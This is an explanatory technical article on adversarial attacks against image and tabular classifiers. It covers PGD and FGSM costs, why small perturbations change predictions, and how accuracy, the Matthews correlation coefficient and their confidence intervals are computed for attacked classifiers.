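Each PGD step needs a forward pass and a backward pass, the same work as a whole FGSM attack apart from the final check. A run of K steps with R starts therefore costs about K·R times as much as FGSM. Mądry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3 with several combinations:

| Attack | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.8% |
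| FGSM | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 2,000 | 89.3% |

The strongest attack needed 50 times as many gradient computations as the 40-step attack with one start and lowered accuracy by another 3.9 percentage points. It is still practical for a small network. Inkawhich's program ran FGSM about 70,000 times in two and a half minutes. At that speed, 40 steps on 10,000 images would take roughly a quarter of an hour, and 2,000 gradients per image would take about twelve hours. Processing images in batches would shorten both times.

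A program can also drop an image after its first wrong prediction. This saves most of the computation on a fragile classifier, but little on the network in the table, where at least 89.3% of the images must go through every restart. Running time is a bigger problem in adversarial training, which repeats the attack for every batch. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli describe training with PGD as an order of magnitude slower than ordinary training.

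### Do different starts reach similar losses?

The inner problem has many local maxima, so one run of PGD could end at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, using networks with ordinary training and with adversarial training. For each image and network, the final losses were within a narrow range, without outliers. In separate plots of 20 runs, the loss rose quickly and then levelled off.

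The PGD runs ended at different perturbations, which were about as far apart as random points in the permitted region. The loss dipped in the middle of a straight line between two end points, but stayed well above the loss at a random point. PGD had found many separate local maxima with similar loss values.

Mądry and colleagues conjecture from this evidence that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary. A first-order attack uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. They expect no such attack to find much higher peaks in the loss than PGD does, so a network that resists PGD should resist other first-order attacks too. They compare this restriction on the attacker to the assumption in cryptography that an attacker has limited computing power.

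The conjecture allows for isolated higher peaks that gradient methods rarely find. It doesn't cover methods that analyse the network's weights directly, or perturbations outside the permitted region. Predictions can also differ between runs that reach similar losses. In the table above, raising the number of starts from one to twenty lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%, so the choice of start decided the outcome for nearly 3% of the images.

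Running PGD from many starting points can find many more adversarial examples than running it from one. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested a small convolutional MNIST network trained with logit squeezing, a penalty on large class scores. They used ε = 0.3 on a [0, 1] scale and 1,000 test images. With 40 steps of 0.01 and one start, the network's accuracy was 70.6%. It fell to 39.0% with 200 steps of about 0.2, and to 5.0% when they added 10,000 restarts. An adversarially trained network fell only from 95.2% to 88.0% under the same three attacks.

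Mosbach and colleagues also plotted the losses from 10,000 starts on single images, using a network trained with a related penalty. On some images, only a few starts led to an error. They attribute this to a distorted loss surface with many local maxima, a form of gradient masking, in which misleading gradients make the network look more robust than it is. Losses therefore concentrate only on some networks, so an evaluator has to check each one.

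Even a network without this distortion can have errors that PGD misses. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used an exact method to measure how many it misses on small MNIST networks. They described each hidden unit with linear constraints and a variable that is 1 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise. A solver then either finds a permitted perturbation that causes an error or proves that none exists. This is feasible because few units can switch between active and inactive within the permitted region. In one convolutional network with 4,804 units, only 121 could switch on average at ε = 0.1, and the solver took about 3.5 seconds per image.

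The table gives their results for this network and for three others of the same design, each trained to resist perturbations of the size in its row. The error rates include images that the network misclassifies even without an attack.

| ε | Error rate found by PGD | True error rate | Share of errors PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 6% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 12% |
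| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 20% |

For a PGD-trained network with two hidden layers of 200 units, the error rates at ε = 0.1 were 9.03% and 9.74%. These results show that accuracy under PGD can be almost ten percentage points too high, even for a small network. They don't refute the conjecture about first-order attacks, because the solver doesn't rely on gradients. Tjeng and colleagues found that PGD was far more likely to miss an error when the smallest perturbation that would cause it was close to ε.

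## Why does such a small change alter the prediction?

A classifier combines all its input values into each class score, and a gradient attack shifts every value in the direction that makes the correct class less likely. Each shift has a tiny effect, but over hundreds of values they can add up to a large change in the score. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this linear explanation together with FGSM in 2014. Other researchers find it incomplete because it doesn't explain why so many correctly classified inputs lie close to misclassified ones.

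### Many small shifts add up

In a linear classifier with n weights whose average absolute value is m, FGSM shifts the score by εmn because it matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel. The average shift is then zero, and its typical size (standard deviation) is εm√n when all the weights are equally large. The aligned shift is therefore √n times the typical random shift, or 28 times for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

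Suppose m = 0.05, ε = 0.1, and the classifier's score for the true class is 2.94, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95. Without clipping, FGSM lowers the score by 3.92, to −0.98, and the probability to 0.27. Random signs typically change the score by 0.14, which keeps the probability between 0.94 and 0.96.

If the weights differ in size, the ratio is smaller than √n. It is about 22 for 784 weights drawn from a normal distribution, and close to 1 if a single weight dominates.

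The same reasoning applies approximately to neural networks, with the input gradient in place of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers deliberately make networks behave almost linearly so they are easier to train. Even when hidden units have an S-shaped response, designers tune them to stay mostly in the nearly linear part of the curve.

The formula εmn doesn't prove that a classifier with many inputs is fragile, because the score on the unaltered input may also grow with n. If each pixel of an image is replaced by a block of four identical pixels that keep its original weight, the score and the aligned shift both quadruple, so the attacker needs the same ε as before. The linear explanation works only if the unaltered image is poorly aligned with the weights, so that its pixels' contributions to the score partly cancel while those of the perturbation do not.

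### Random noise of the same size

A random-noise control tests whether the direction of a perturbation matters or only its size. Pagonis, Plomaritis and colleagues (2026) ran one in *From Classification to Clinical Trust*, using a network that distinguishes two types of brain tumour, glioma and meningioma, in MRI scans. This 3D network is much larger than the small classifiers discussed so far, with 34 layers and about 8.4 million input values per patient. Its accuracy on unperturbed scans was 96%. Each scan had been standardised, so the perturbations were measured in standard deviations.

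| ε | Predictions changed by FGSM | Predictions changed by random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.9% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 56.7% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 74.3% | 0% |

The counts in the results imply that the test covered 420 scans, the same number that the network had classified correctly with a confidence above 0.9. None of the 420 predictions changed, so the true rate of changed predictions for noise of this size is probably below 1%. However, these were confident predictions, and less certain ones might have changed more often.

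The result fits the linear explanation, which would give a ratio of about 2,900 for 8.4 million equal weights. It also fits any other explanation in which the boundary between the classes is close in a few directions and far in most others.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, calculated how rarely noise finds such directions. Suppose that the boundary near an input is flat and lies at a distance d, and that a random change comes from a ball of radius r around the input, where r is at least d. The probability that the change crosses the boundary is at most

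½ (1 − d²/r²)^(n/2)

With 784 inputs, random noise up to five times as large as the distance to the decision boundary has at most about a 6 in 100 million chance of crossing it. With four inputs, the upper bound is 46% and the exact probability is 33%.

They then compared attacks with noise on real networks. One set of experiments used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 grey images of clothing, with a separate convolutional network of about 1.3 million parameters for each pair of classes. The attack was a version of FGSM that moves along the gradient itself and stops at the shortest step that causes an error. Median clean test accuracy was 99.4%, and the attack succeeded on a median of 53% of the images. For each of these images, they drew 2,000 random changes. When the changes were up to twice as long as the successful attack, at least one caused an error on 0.09% of the images. The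 share was 13% at five times the length and 57% at ten times.

Noise was therefore far less effective than the attack, but more effective than the formula allows. By the formula, 2,000 draws at five times the length should succeed on at most about 0.01% of images. Either the real boundaries are curved, or they pass closer to the images than the attack could detect, since it tries only one direction.

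Training on random noise is also a poor defence, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with a maxout network. They point out that the noise has an expected effect of zero on a weighted sum, so it often makes the training example no harder. Sutton and colleagues found that training CIFAR-10 networks with random noise changed their vulnerability little, and that large noise lowered their accuracy on unaltered images.

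### Why high accuracy does not imply a large margin

Here the margin of an input means its distance from the decision boundary, the set of points where the prediction changes. When a two-class linear classifier predicts correctly, this distance is the score margin used earlier divided by ‖w‖₁ for L-infinity distance, or by ‖w‖₂ for Euclidean distance.

Accuracy depends only on which side of the boundary each input is on. If every test input is on the correct side but only 0.001 from the boundary, accuracy is 100%, and an attack with ε = 0.002 can reduce it to zero.

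A confident prediction doesn't guarantee a large margin either. If training doubles all the weights of a linear classifier without a bias, every score doubles and the loss on correct examples falls, but the decision boundary doesn't move. In the earlier example with four inputs, doubling the weights would raise the probability of the correct class from 0.70 to 0.85, but an ε just above 0.17 would still change the prediction.

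The brain-tumour network is an example of high accuracy without a large margin. It correctly classified 98.5% of the meningiomas in the test set and 94% of the gliomas, but the meningioma predictions were easier to change. At ε = 0.05, FGSM changed 98.5% of the meningioma predictions it was tested on and 53.7% of the glioma predictions.

Sutton and colleagues use a geometric model to explain how high accuracy and small margins can occur together. The examples of each class are spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, and the boundary is a flat surface halfway between the two centres. In many dimensions, almost all the volume of a ball lies near any flat slice through its centre. Most examples are therefore about as far from the boundary as the centre of their ball is, even if the balls overlap heavily.

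With 784 inputs and centres 0.1 from the boundary, the model guarantees at least 99% accuracy, but also that a change of length 0.2 can reverse the prediction for at least 99% of examples. Guaranteeing the same accuracy requires a distance of 0.48 with 30 inputs and 0.93 with four, so in this model a highly accurate classifier with few inputs must have a larger margin.

Sutton and colleagues also found that when two classes touch along a flat boundary, random noise causes errors at a roughly constant rate, regardless of the number of dimensions. Even a small gap between the classes makes such errors rare but leaves the examples easy to attack. A classifier that passes a noise test may therefore still be vulnerable to attack.

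Goodfellow and colleagues note that a network with enough hidden units, unlike a linear classifier, can in principle keep its output constant around every training example and still separate the classes. Ordinary training doesn't require this, though, because it rewards only correct and confident answers on the training examples themselves.

### Boundaries tilted towards unimportant directions

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reject the linear explanation on three grounds. They find its formal argument unconvincing and describe classes of images on which linear models are not vulnerable to adversarial examples. They also observe that the perturbations that fool a linear classifier of 3s and 7s look very different from those that fool GoogLeNet.

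An alternative proposal is that a boundary can lie close to the data because it is tilted. Training data vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. Tilting the boundary towards a direction of little variation barely affects the training predictions but can bring the boundary much closer to every example.

A small change can alter a prediction when the classifier gives a large weight to an input that never varied during training. Suppose the first input, x₁, is 1 for every positive example and −1 for every negative one, and the second, x₂, is always 0. The scores x₁ and x₁ + 10x₂ then agree on every example. An attacker needs an ε above 1 to change a prediction based on the first score, but only above 1/11, or about 0.09, for the second, because the attacker can also change x₂. The pixels at the edge of an MNIST image are similar to x₂ because they are nearly always black.

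In real data the second input would vary slightly, and a classifier might give it a large weight to fit a few unusual examples. Tanay and Griffin therefore link tilting to overfitting. Regularisation limits tilting by penalising large weights. In their analysis, very strong regularisation makes a linear classifier choose the class with the nearest average image, and adversarial examples are then weakest. With very weak regularisation and the same number of inputs, the classifier overfits by tilting its boundary, and strong adversarial examples appear.

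The tilting and linear explanations are compatible for a linear classifier, because a tilt towards an unimportant direction increases ‖w‖₁ without increasing the scores of the training examples. However, Goodfellow and colleagues emphasise the number of inputs as the cause, while Tanay and Griffin emphasise the boundary's orientation relative to the data.

*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to adversarial training and conjectures that this training removes the tilt. That would explain why perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks keep images closer to the natural ones, but other effects of the training could produce the same pattern.

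### Fragile features that help accuracy

In the tilting account, the direction an attacker exploits may carry no useful information. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued instead that networks learn patterns that do predict the class but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. People don't notice these patterns, so the altered image looks unchanged to them.

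Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated a central experiment from that work on five medical datasets, with images of 32 by 32 pixels. It has four steps:

1. Train a network on the original images.
2. For each training image it classifies correctly, choose a class at random and use 100 steps of PGD, with ε = 4/255, to make the network predict that class.
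3. Give the altered image the chosen class as its new label. To a specialist, the image now looks unchanged but mislabelled.
4. Train a second network on these images alone and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The visible content of the altered images has no connection with their labels, so a network that learned only from that content would do no better than chance. The second network's balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) was 59.2% on the tissue images of PathMNIST, where chance is 11%, and 81.6% on the two-class chest X-rays of PneumoniaMNIST. The second network had therefore learned something from the patterns introduced by the attack that was also true of ordinary images.

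If fragile patterns are useful, removing them should lower accuracy, and adversarial training did lower it. On PathMNIST, balanced accuracy on unaltered images fell from 88.6% to 76.1%. Across the five datasets, the adversarially trained networks kept 57% to 74% balanced accuracy under a strong set of attacks, while the ordinary networks fell to almost zero.

The fragile patterns were also sensitive to unoptimised disturbances such as blur, compression and stronger noise. The ordinary PathMNIST network reached only 24.9% under these disturbances, while the adversarially trained one reached 45.8%. The resistance to small random noise that Pagonis and colleagues found therefore does not guarantee resistance to larger or more structured changes.

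The relabelling experiment is strong evidence that predictive, fragile patterns exist, but it doesn't show that every successful perturbation uses one. Mouton and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to such patterns "at least in part". Their networks were large, and a small network might learn fewer of these patterns.

The linear explanation is consistent with these results. Many pixels may each carry a little information about the class, and a classifier becomes more accurate by using all of them. An attacker can then reverse all these weak signals at once.

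### The number of inputs and the geometry of the data

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2018) studied how gradient attacks relate to the number of inputs, n, in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. A short calculation suggests why n might matter. Training commonly starts with random weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n, which keeps the sums inside the network on a similar scale for any n. The aligned shift is then proportional to ε√n, while the random shift depends only on ε. If training doesn't change this relation, quadrupling the number of inputs would halve the ε that an attacker needs.

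Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues tested the effect of image size directly in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026). They reduced the same images, both photographs and generated ones, to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. They then trained 192 networks, each at one image size and all much larger than the classifiers in the MNIST experiments. For each network, they measured the distortion (the average squared change per pixel value) at which an iterative attack succeeded on 90% of the images.

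Larger images needed less distortion to change the prediction. For the most robust network at each size, the distortion fell by a factor of about 6 on photographs of food and by more than 20 when the task was to identify which image generator had made a picture. On the food photographs, the typical change per pixel value fell from about 4.5 grey levels to 1.9.

For these robust networks, the perturbations needed to reach the boundary became longer in Euclidean distance as the images grew, even though each pixel changed less on average. The largest images have 39 times as many values as the smallest, so at a constant Euclidean distance the average squared change would have fallen by a factor of 39, but it fell by less. Larger images also show finer detail, so the experiment varies the available information as well as the number of inputs.

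According to several mathematical proofs, adversarial examples are unavoidable in high dimensions if each class is spread smoothly through the space of possible inputs. When a region fills less than half of a high-dimensional cube, nearly all of the region's points lie close to its boundary, so a small change could push them out.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes don't meet this assumption. They enclosed each class in a box and estimated that the box's volume shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixels grows. With the measured values, the formula from one of the proofs gives a negative lower limit for a probability, so it predicts nothing. The boxes are a rough measure, and the estimates required at least 30,000 artificially varied images per class. The results still count against the claim that geometry alone makes fragile classifiers inevitable,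 but they leave open how much of the fragility comes from the data and how much from the networks.

### What changes with few inputs

The gap between FGSM and random noise should narrow when there are few inputs. The table assumes a linear classifier with weights of equal magnitude and an ε three times as large as FGSM needs to change the prediction.

| Inputs | Aligned shift divided by typical random shift | Chance that random signs change the prediction |
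|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 31% |
| 30 | 5.5 | 2.1% |
| 784 | 28 | Less than 10⁻¹⁹ |

A linear classifier with four inputs cannot be both easy to attack and almost immune to noise of similar size. This follows from how a linear score is calculated, so it holds regardless of why the decision boundary is close to the input.

The accounts differ on how fragile a small network with few inputs should be. If fragility comes mainly from adding up many small shifts, such a network should resist a small ε. The two-ball model implies the same, because high accuracy with few inputs requires a larger margin. Tilting, however, can make even a two-input classifier fragile, especially if two columns of a table measure nearly the same thing, such as blood pressure in the left and right arms. The difference between the two readings hardly varies, but a classifier may still give it a large weight. Under the fragile-features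 account, the network's fragility depends on whether the table contains weak but useful signals that a small change can reverse.

An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by keeping the task fixed and changing one thing at a time. If stronger regularisation or removing a nearly duplicate column makes the network much harder to attack, that favours the tilting explanation. The fragile-features explanation is favoured if robustness improves only when clean accuracy falls.

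The experiments on noise, relabelled images and image size all used at least 784 inputs. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) confines the perturbation to a smaller subspace, but the network keeps all its inputs. Alajaji's detector of malicious traffic has only 21 features and still lost about 13 percentage points of accuracy to FGSM at ε = 0.1, so a classifier doesn't need hundreds of inputs to be vulnerable. With 21 equal weights, the aligned shift would be only 4.6 times the typical random one. Such a large loss at such a small ε suggests that many records lay close to the boundary, which could result from tilting, fragile features or overlapping classes.

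## How are accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient calculated for an attacked classifier?

A confusion matrix is a table that counts test inputs by true class and predicted class. To measure an attack's effect, an evaluator builds one matrix from the unaltered test inputs and another from the attacked versions of the same inputs. Accuracy and MCC each summarize a matrix as a single number.

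### The matrix before and after an attack

With two classes, evaluators call one of them positive, usually the condition of interest, such as an illness. The matrix then has four cells:

- True positives (TP) are positive inputs that the classifier labels positive.
- False negatives (FN) are positive inputs that it labels negative.
- False positives (FP) are negative inputs that it labels positive.
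- True negatives (TN) are negative inputs that it labels negative.

Accuracy is (TP + TN)/n, where n is the number of test inputs. Clean accuracy comes from the first matrix and accuracy under attack from the second. Suppose a classifier is tested on the records of 100 ill and 100 healthy patients:

| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 90 | 10 | 6 | 94 | 92% | 0.84 |
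| After the attack | 60 | 40 | 20 | 80 | 70% | 0.41 |

The attack changes predictions but not true classes, so TP + FN and FP + TN both stay at 100. If these totals differ between the two matrices, the evaluator has left out some inputs. For example, a program that attacks only the 184 records classified correctly before the attack, and leaves the other 16 out of the total, would report an accuracy of 140/184, or 76%. Counting the 16 as errors, as Inkawhich's program does, gives the correct 70%.

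### Attack success rate and its two denominators

In the example, the attack made 44 correct predictions wrong and corrected none of the 16 existing errors. Evaluators can turn these counts into two different success rates:

| Denominator | What counts as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All test inputs | Any wrong prediction after the attack | 60/200 = 30% |
| Inputs classified correctly before the attack | A correct prediction that becomes wrong | 44/184 = 24% |

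The rate over all inputs is 1 minus accuracy under attack, so it includes errors that the attack did not cause. For a classifier with 75% clean accuracy, this rate is 25% even at ε = 0, when the attack does nothing, while the rate over correctly classified inputs is zero. If the attack corrects no errors, the second rate equals 1 − (accuracy under attack)/(clean accuracy), so a reader can convert between the two when a study gives clean accuracy.

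Some studies, such as Pagonis and colleagues' work on brain scans, count any changed prediction as a successful attack, even if the change corrects a wrong prediction. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues distinguish this definition from ones that compare the new prediction with the true class. They expect the definitions to be nearly equivalent when the classifier is accurate and the perturbation is too small to change the true class.

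### MCC for two classes

MCC uses all four cells:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

For the attacked classifier in the example, the numerator of MCC is 60·80 − 20·40 = 4,000. The denominator is √(80·100·100·120), or about 9,798, so MCC is 0.41.

This is Pearson's correlation, the usual measure of how closely two variables follow a straight line, applied to two lists of zeros and ones. Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, give the proof. For each input, let x be 1 if the true class is positive and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 if the predicted class is positive and 0 otherwise. The average of x is (TP + FN)/n, the average of y is (TP + FP)/n, and the average of their product is TP/n. The covariance is the average product minus the product of the averages:

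TP/n − (TP + FN)(TP + FP)/n² = (TP·TN − FP·FN)/n²

The two sides are equal because n is the sum of the four cells. A variable that is always 0 or 1 has variance a(1 − a), where a is its average. So x has variance (TP + FN)(TN + FP)/n², and y has variance (TP + FP)(TN + FN)/n². Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the MCC formula.

*smartcor* (2026), a paper on choosing correlation methods, emphasises that this is an algebraic identity that needs no statistical assumptions, so any program that computes Pearson's correlation can compute MCC from the two lists.

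Udny Yule described the Matthews correlation coefficient in 1912, and statisticians know it as the phi coefficient. The biochemist Brian Matthews used it in 1975 to compare predicted and observed protein structures. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, credit Baldi and colleagues with proposing it in 2000 as a standard measure for machine learning.

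An MCC of 1 means that every prediction is correct. An MCC of 0 means that the classifier labels positive and negative inputs as positive at the same rate, so its predictions carry no information about the true class. A classifier that picks each label by coin toss has an expected MCC of 0.

At an MCC of −1, every prediction is wrong, and a user who knew this could recover every true class by reversing the predictions. An attack can push the MCC below zero because the attacker uses the true label to choose each perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic classifier of 3s and 7s misclassified 99% of attacked images, which corresponds to an MCC of about −0.98.

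With two classes and a fixed set of test inputs, turning a correct prediction into a wrong one always lowers MCC. If an attack fools every input it can, it therefore gives both the lowest possible MCC and the lowest possible accuracy.

### When all predictions fall in one class

An attack can push every prediction into the same class. If the classifier in the example labelled all 200 attacked records "ill", TP and FP would each be 100, and FN and TN would each be 0. MCC would then be undefined, because its numerator and denominator would both be zero.

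By convention, MCC is 0 in this case. Chicco and Jurman justify the convention by replacing the two empty cells with a small number h. With a and b for the other two cells, the formula becomes

MCC = h(a − b) / √[2h(a + b)(a + h)(b + h)]

The numerator shrinks in proportion to h and the denominator only in proportion to √h, so the ratio approaches 0 as h does. A value of 0 also makes sense because a prediction that never varies can't distinguish the classes. However, a classifier that always predicts the same class then gets the same score as one that guesses at random, and only the confusion matrix distinguishes the two.

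If three of the four cells are empty, all test inputs belong to one class and the predictions are either all correct or all wrong. Chicco and Jurman assign an MCC of 1 or −1 in these cases. These values are a convention, since MCC approaches ½ when TP is the only filled cell and the other three cells hold the same small number that shrinks toward zero. Such test sets can occur in computer security, where an evaluator may test an attack only on malicious files. The share of malicious files that the classifier still detects is then a better score, because MCC can't measure how well a classifier separates two classes if the test set contains only one.

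### More than two classes

Jan Gorodkin extended MCC to any number of classes in 2004, for predictions of RNA structure that included an "unknown" category. His coefficient represents the true classes by one list of zeros and ones per class, and the predictions in the same way. It adds up the covariances for all the classes and divides the sum by the square root of the product of the two summed variances. In terms of counts,

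MCC = (c·n − Σ pₖtₖ) / √[(n² − Σ pₖ²)(n² − Σ tₖ²)]

Here c is the number of correct predictions, tₖ is the number of inputs in class k, and pₖ is the number the classifier assigns to class k. With two classes, the formula gives the same value as the one above. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) notes that the factor containing tₖ depends only on the dataset. An attack can therefore change MCC only through c and pₖ.

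Suppose a classifier of handwritten 4s, 7s and 9s gives these predictions for 300 attacked images:

| True class | Predicted 4 | Predicted 7 | Predicted 9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| 7 | 5 | 70 | 25 | 100 |
| 9 | 20 | 10 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 75 | 90 | 135 | 300 |

The diagonal contains 190 correct predictions, so accuracy is 63.3%. The calculation of MCC has four parts:

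1. Σ pₖtₖ = 75·100 + 90·100 + 135·100 = 30,000, so the numerator is 190·300 − 30,000 = 27,000.
2. n² − Σ pₖ² = 90,000 − (5,625 + 8,100 + 18,225) = 58,050.
3. n² − Σ tₖ² = 90,000 − 30,000 = 60,000.
4. MCC = 27,000/√(58,050·60,000) = 0.457.

MCC has other multi-class versions, so a study should specify which one it uses. *Statistical Inference of the Matthews Correlation Coefficient for Multiclass Classification* (Tamura, Itaya and colleagues, 2025) compares Gorodkin's coefficient with two averages. The macro-average is the mean of the two-class MCCs for each class against all the others. The micro-average sums each of the four confusion-matrix cells over all classes before applying the two-class formula, and always equals (K·accuracy − 1)/(K − 1) for K classes. In the example, the macro-average is 0.460 and the micro-average is 0.450, both close to Gorodkin's 0.457. The three measures can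 differ much more when class sizes are unequal. For one simulated three-class problem, the paper reports a macro-average of 0.59, a micro-average of 0.81 and a Gorodkin coefficient of 0.67.

### When MCC only rescales accuracy

Suppose that K classes are equally common in the test set and that the classifier predicts each of them equally often. Then every tₖ and pₖ is n/K, and both Σ pₖtₖ and the sums of squares are n²/K. Writing A for accuracy, so that c = A·n, gives

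MCC = (A·n² − n²/K) / (n² − n²/K) = (K·A − 1)/(K − 1)

With two classes this is 2A − 1. The formula gives 0 when accuracy is 1/K, the level expected from random guessing, and −1/(K − 1) when every prediction is wrong:

| Accuracy | MCC with 2 classes | MCC with 10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.44 |
| 10% | −0.80 | 0 |
| 0% | −1 | −0.11 |

In this balanced case, accuracy and the number of classes determine MCC, so MCC ranks classifiers with the same number of classes in the same order as accuracy does. But MCC also puts problems with different numbers of classes on a common scale, which is why *Considerations for Radio Frequency Fingerprinting across Multiple Frequency Channels* uses it to report results for an eight-class classifier.

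The same errors can still lower the two scores by different proportions. In the example with 200 patient records, 44 new errors reduced accuracy from 92% to 70%, a relative loss of about a quarter, and MCC from 0.84 to 0.41, a relative loss of about half. The loss is larger for MCC because an MCC of zero corresponds to 50% accuracy in a balanced two-class problem.

The formula can be inexact even when the true classes are equally common, because an attack can concentrate the errors in one predicted class. MCC is then further from zero than the formula predicts. For example, suppose there are ten classes with 100 images each, and the classifier labels all the 8s correctly but misclassifies half of every other class. Accuracy is 55%. If the errors are spread so that each class receives 100 predictions, MCC is 0.50. If the classifier labels all the misclassified images "8", MCC is 0.58, because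 every prediction other than "8" is then correct.

When an evaluator runs PGD with several restarts, different runs may lead to different wrong classes for the same image, so the evaluator has to choose which one to record. Multi-class MCC depends on this choice, but accuracy under attack doesn't.

The MNIST test set is nearly balanced, with 892 to 1,135 images per digit, so the formula gives a good estimate if the predictions are also spread fairly evenly. Under that assumption, Hummel and colleagues' reported clean accuracy of 98.63% corresponds to an MCC of about 0.985. Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout network, with 10.6% accuracy under FGSM, would have an MCC of about 0.01, and their softmax classifier, with 0.1% accuracy under the same attack, would have about −0.11. Unequal classes can make the two scores differ much more, and researchers disagree about whether MCC is then the better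 measure.

### Confidence intervals

A test set is a sample, so a different one would give somewhat different scores. For accuracy, an evaluator can use a standard interval for a proportion, such as Wilson's. With 140 correct predictions out of 200, the 95% interval runs from 63% to 76%. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) notes that such formulas don't apply to MCC, which is not a simple proportion.

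Itaya, Tamura and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient*, derive an interval for two-class MCC. Their method estimates how much MCC would change if the share of inputs in each cell changed slightly. It has four steps:

1. Divide the cells and the row and column totals by n. Let D be the square root of the product of the two row totals and the two column totals.
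2. Compute a sensitivity g for each cell. For TP it is TN/D − ½·MCC·(1/r + 1/s), where r and s are the row and column totals for that cell. For TN, replace TN/D with TP/D. For FP and FN, replace it with −FN/D and −FP/D respectively.
3. Average g² over all test inputs, divide by n, and take the square root. This gives the standard error of MCC.
4. Convert MCC to z = ½ ln[(1 + MCC)/(1 − MCC)], a step known as Fisher's transformation. Divide the standard error by 1 − MCC², go 1.96 times the result to either side of z, and convert both ends back to the MCC scale.

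The attacked classifier has an MCC of 0.41, with sensitivities of 0.71 for TP, 0.48 for TN, −1.74 for FP and −1.16 for FN. The standard error is 0.064, and the 95% interval runs from 0.28 to 0.53. Before the attack, the interval is 0.75 to 0.90. These intervals treat each score separately, so comparing two models on the same inputs requires a paired method.

The transformation in step 4 matters most for small test sets and high scores. Itaya and colleagues simulated a million test sets for each of several settings and counted how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true MCC. With 50 inputs, 10% of them positive, and a true MCC of 0.8, the interval contained the true value 85.8% of the time without the transformation and 94.1% with it. With 1,000 inputs, both rates were close to 95%.

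Textbooks give a simpler standard error for z, 1/√(n − 3), but it assumes that the variables are normally distributed, which binary variables are not. In the same setting, intervals based on it contained the true MCC only about 58% of the time, even with 10,000 inputs.

The bootstrap needs no formula for the standard error and works with more than two classes. The evaluator draws n test inputs at random with replacement, keeping each input's true class together with its prediction under attack, and computes MCC. The evaluator repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the MCC values form the 95% confidence interval. Tamura and colleagues also provide formulas for multi-class MCC.

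Both methods fail to give a useful interval for MCC if the classifier mislabels every attacked input. With two classes, MCC is then −1, Fisher's transformation is undefined, and every bootstrap sample also gives −1. Wilson's interval for accuracy still works, and runs from 0% to 1.9% if none of 200 predictions is correct.

All these intervals account only for the random choice of test inputs, not for variation between training runs or between PGD's random starts. Neither the intervals nor a larger test set can correct for errors that the attack missed, like those that Tjeng and colleagues found with an exact solver.

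## When do accuracy and MCC disagree about the damage?

Accuracy and MCC carry the same information when the classes in a test set are equally common and the classifier predicts them equally often. They can differ widely when one class is rare or when an attack pushes most predictions into one class. In a two-class test, every correct prediction that an attack turns into an error lowers both scores, but the scores can fall by different amounts and can rank two attacks differently.

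### Losing the rare class

Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 patients, of whom 50 are ill (the positive class) and 950 are healthy. The table shows its predictions before any attack and after each of three attacks.

| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 45 | 5 | 10 | 940 | 0.985 | 0.85 |
| 40 more ill patients missed | 5 | 45 | 10 | 940 | 0.945 | 0.16 |
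| 40 more false alarms | 45 | 5 | 50 | 900 | 0.945 | 0.63 |
| Every patient labelled healthy | 0 | 50 | 0 | 950 | 0.950 | 0 |

When the classifier misses 40 more ill patients, the new errors make up only 4% of the test set, so accuracy falls from 0.985 to 0.945. But the classifier now finds 10% of the ill patients instead of 90%, and MCC falls from 0.85 to 0.16.

If the same number of new errors falls on healthy patients instead, accuracy is again 0.945. The classifier still finds 90% of the ill patients, but about half of the patients it flags are healthy, and MCC is 0.63. Accuracy depends only on the number of errors, while MCC also depends on which class they fall in.

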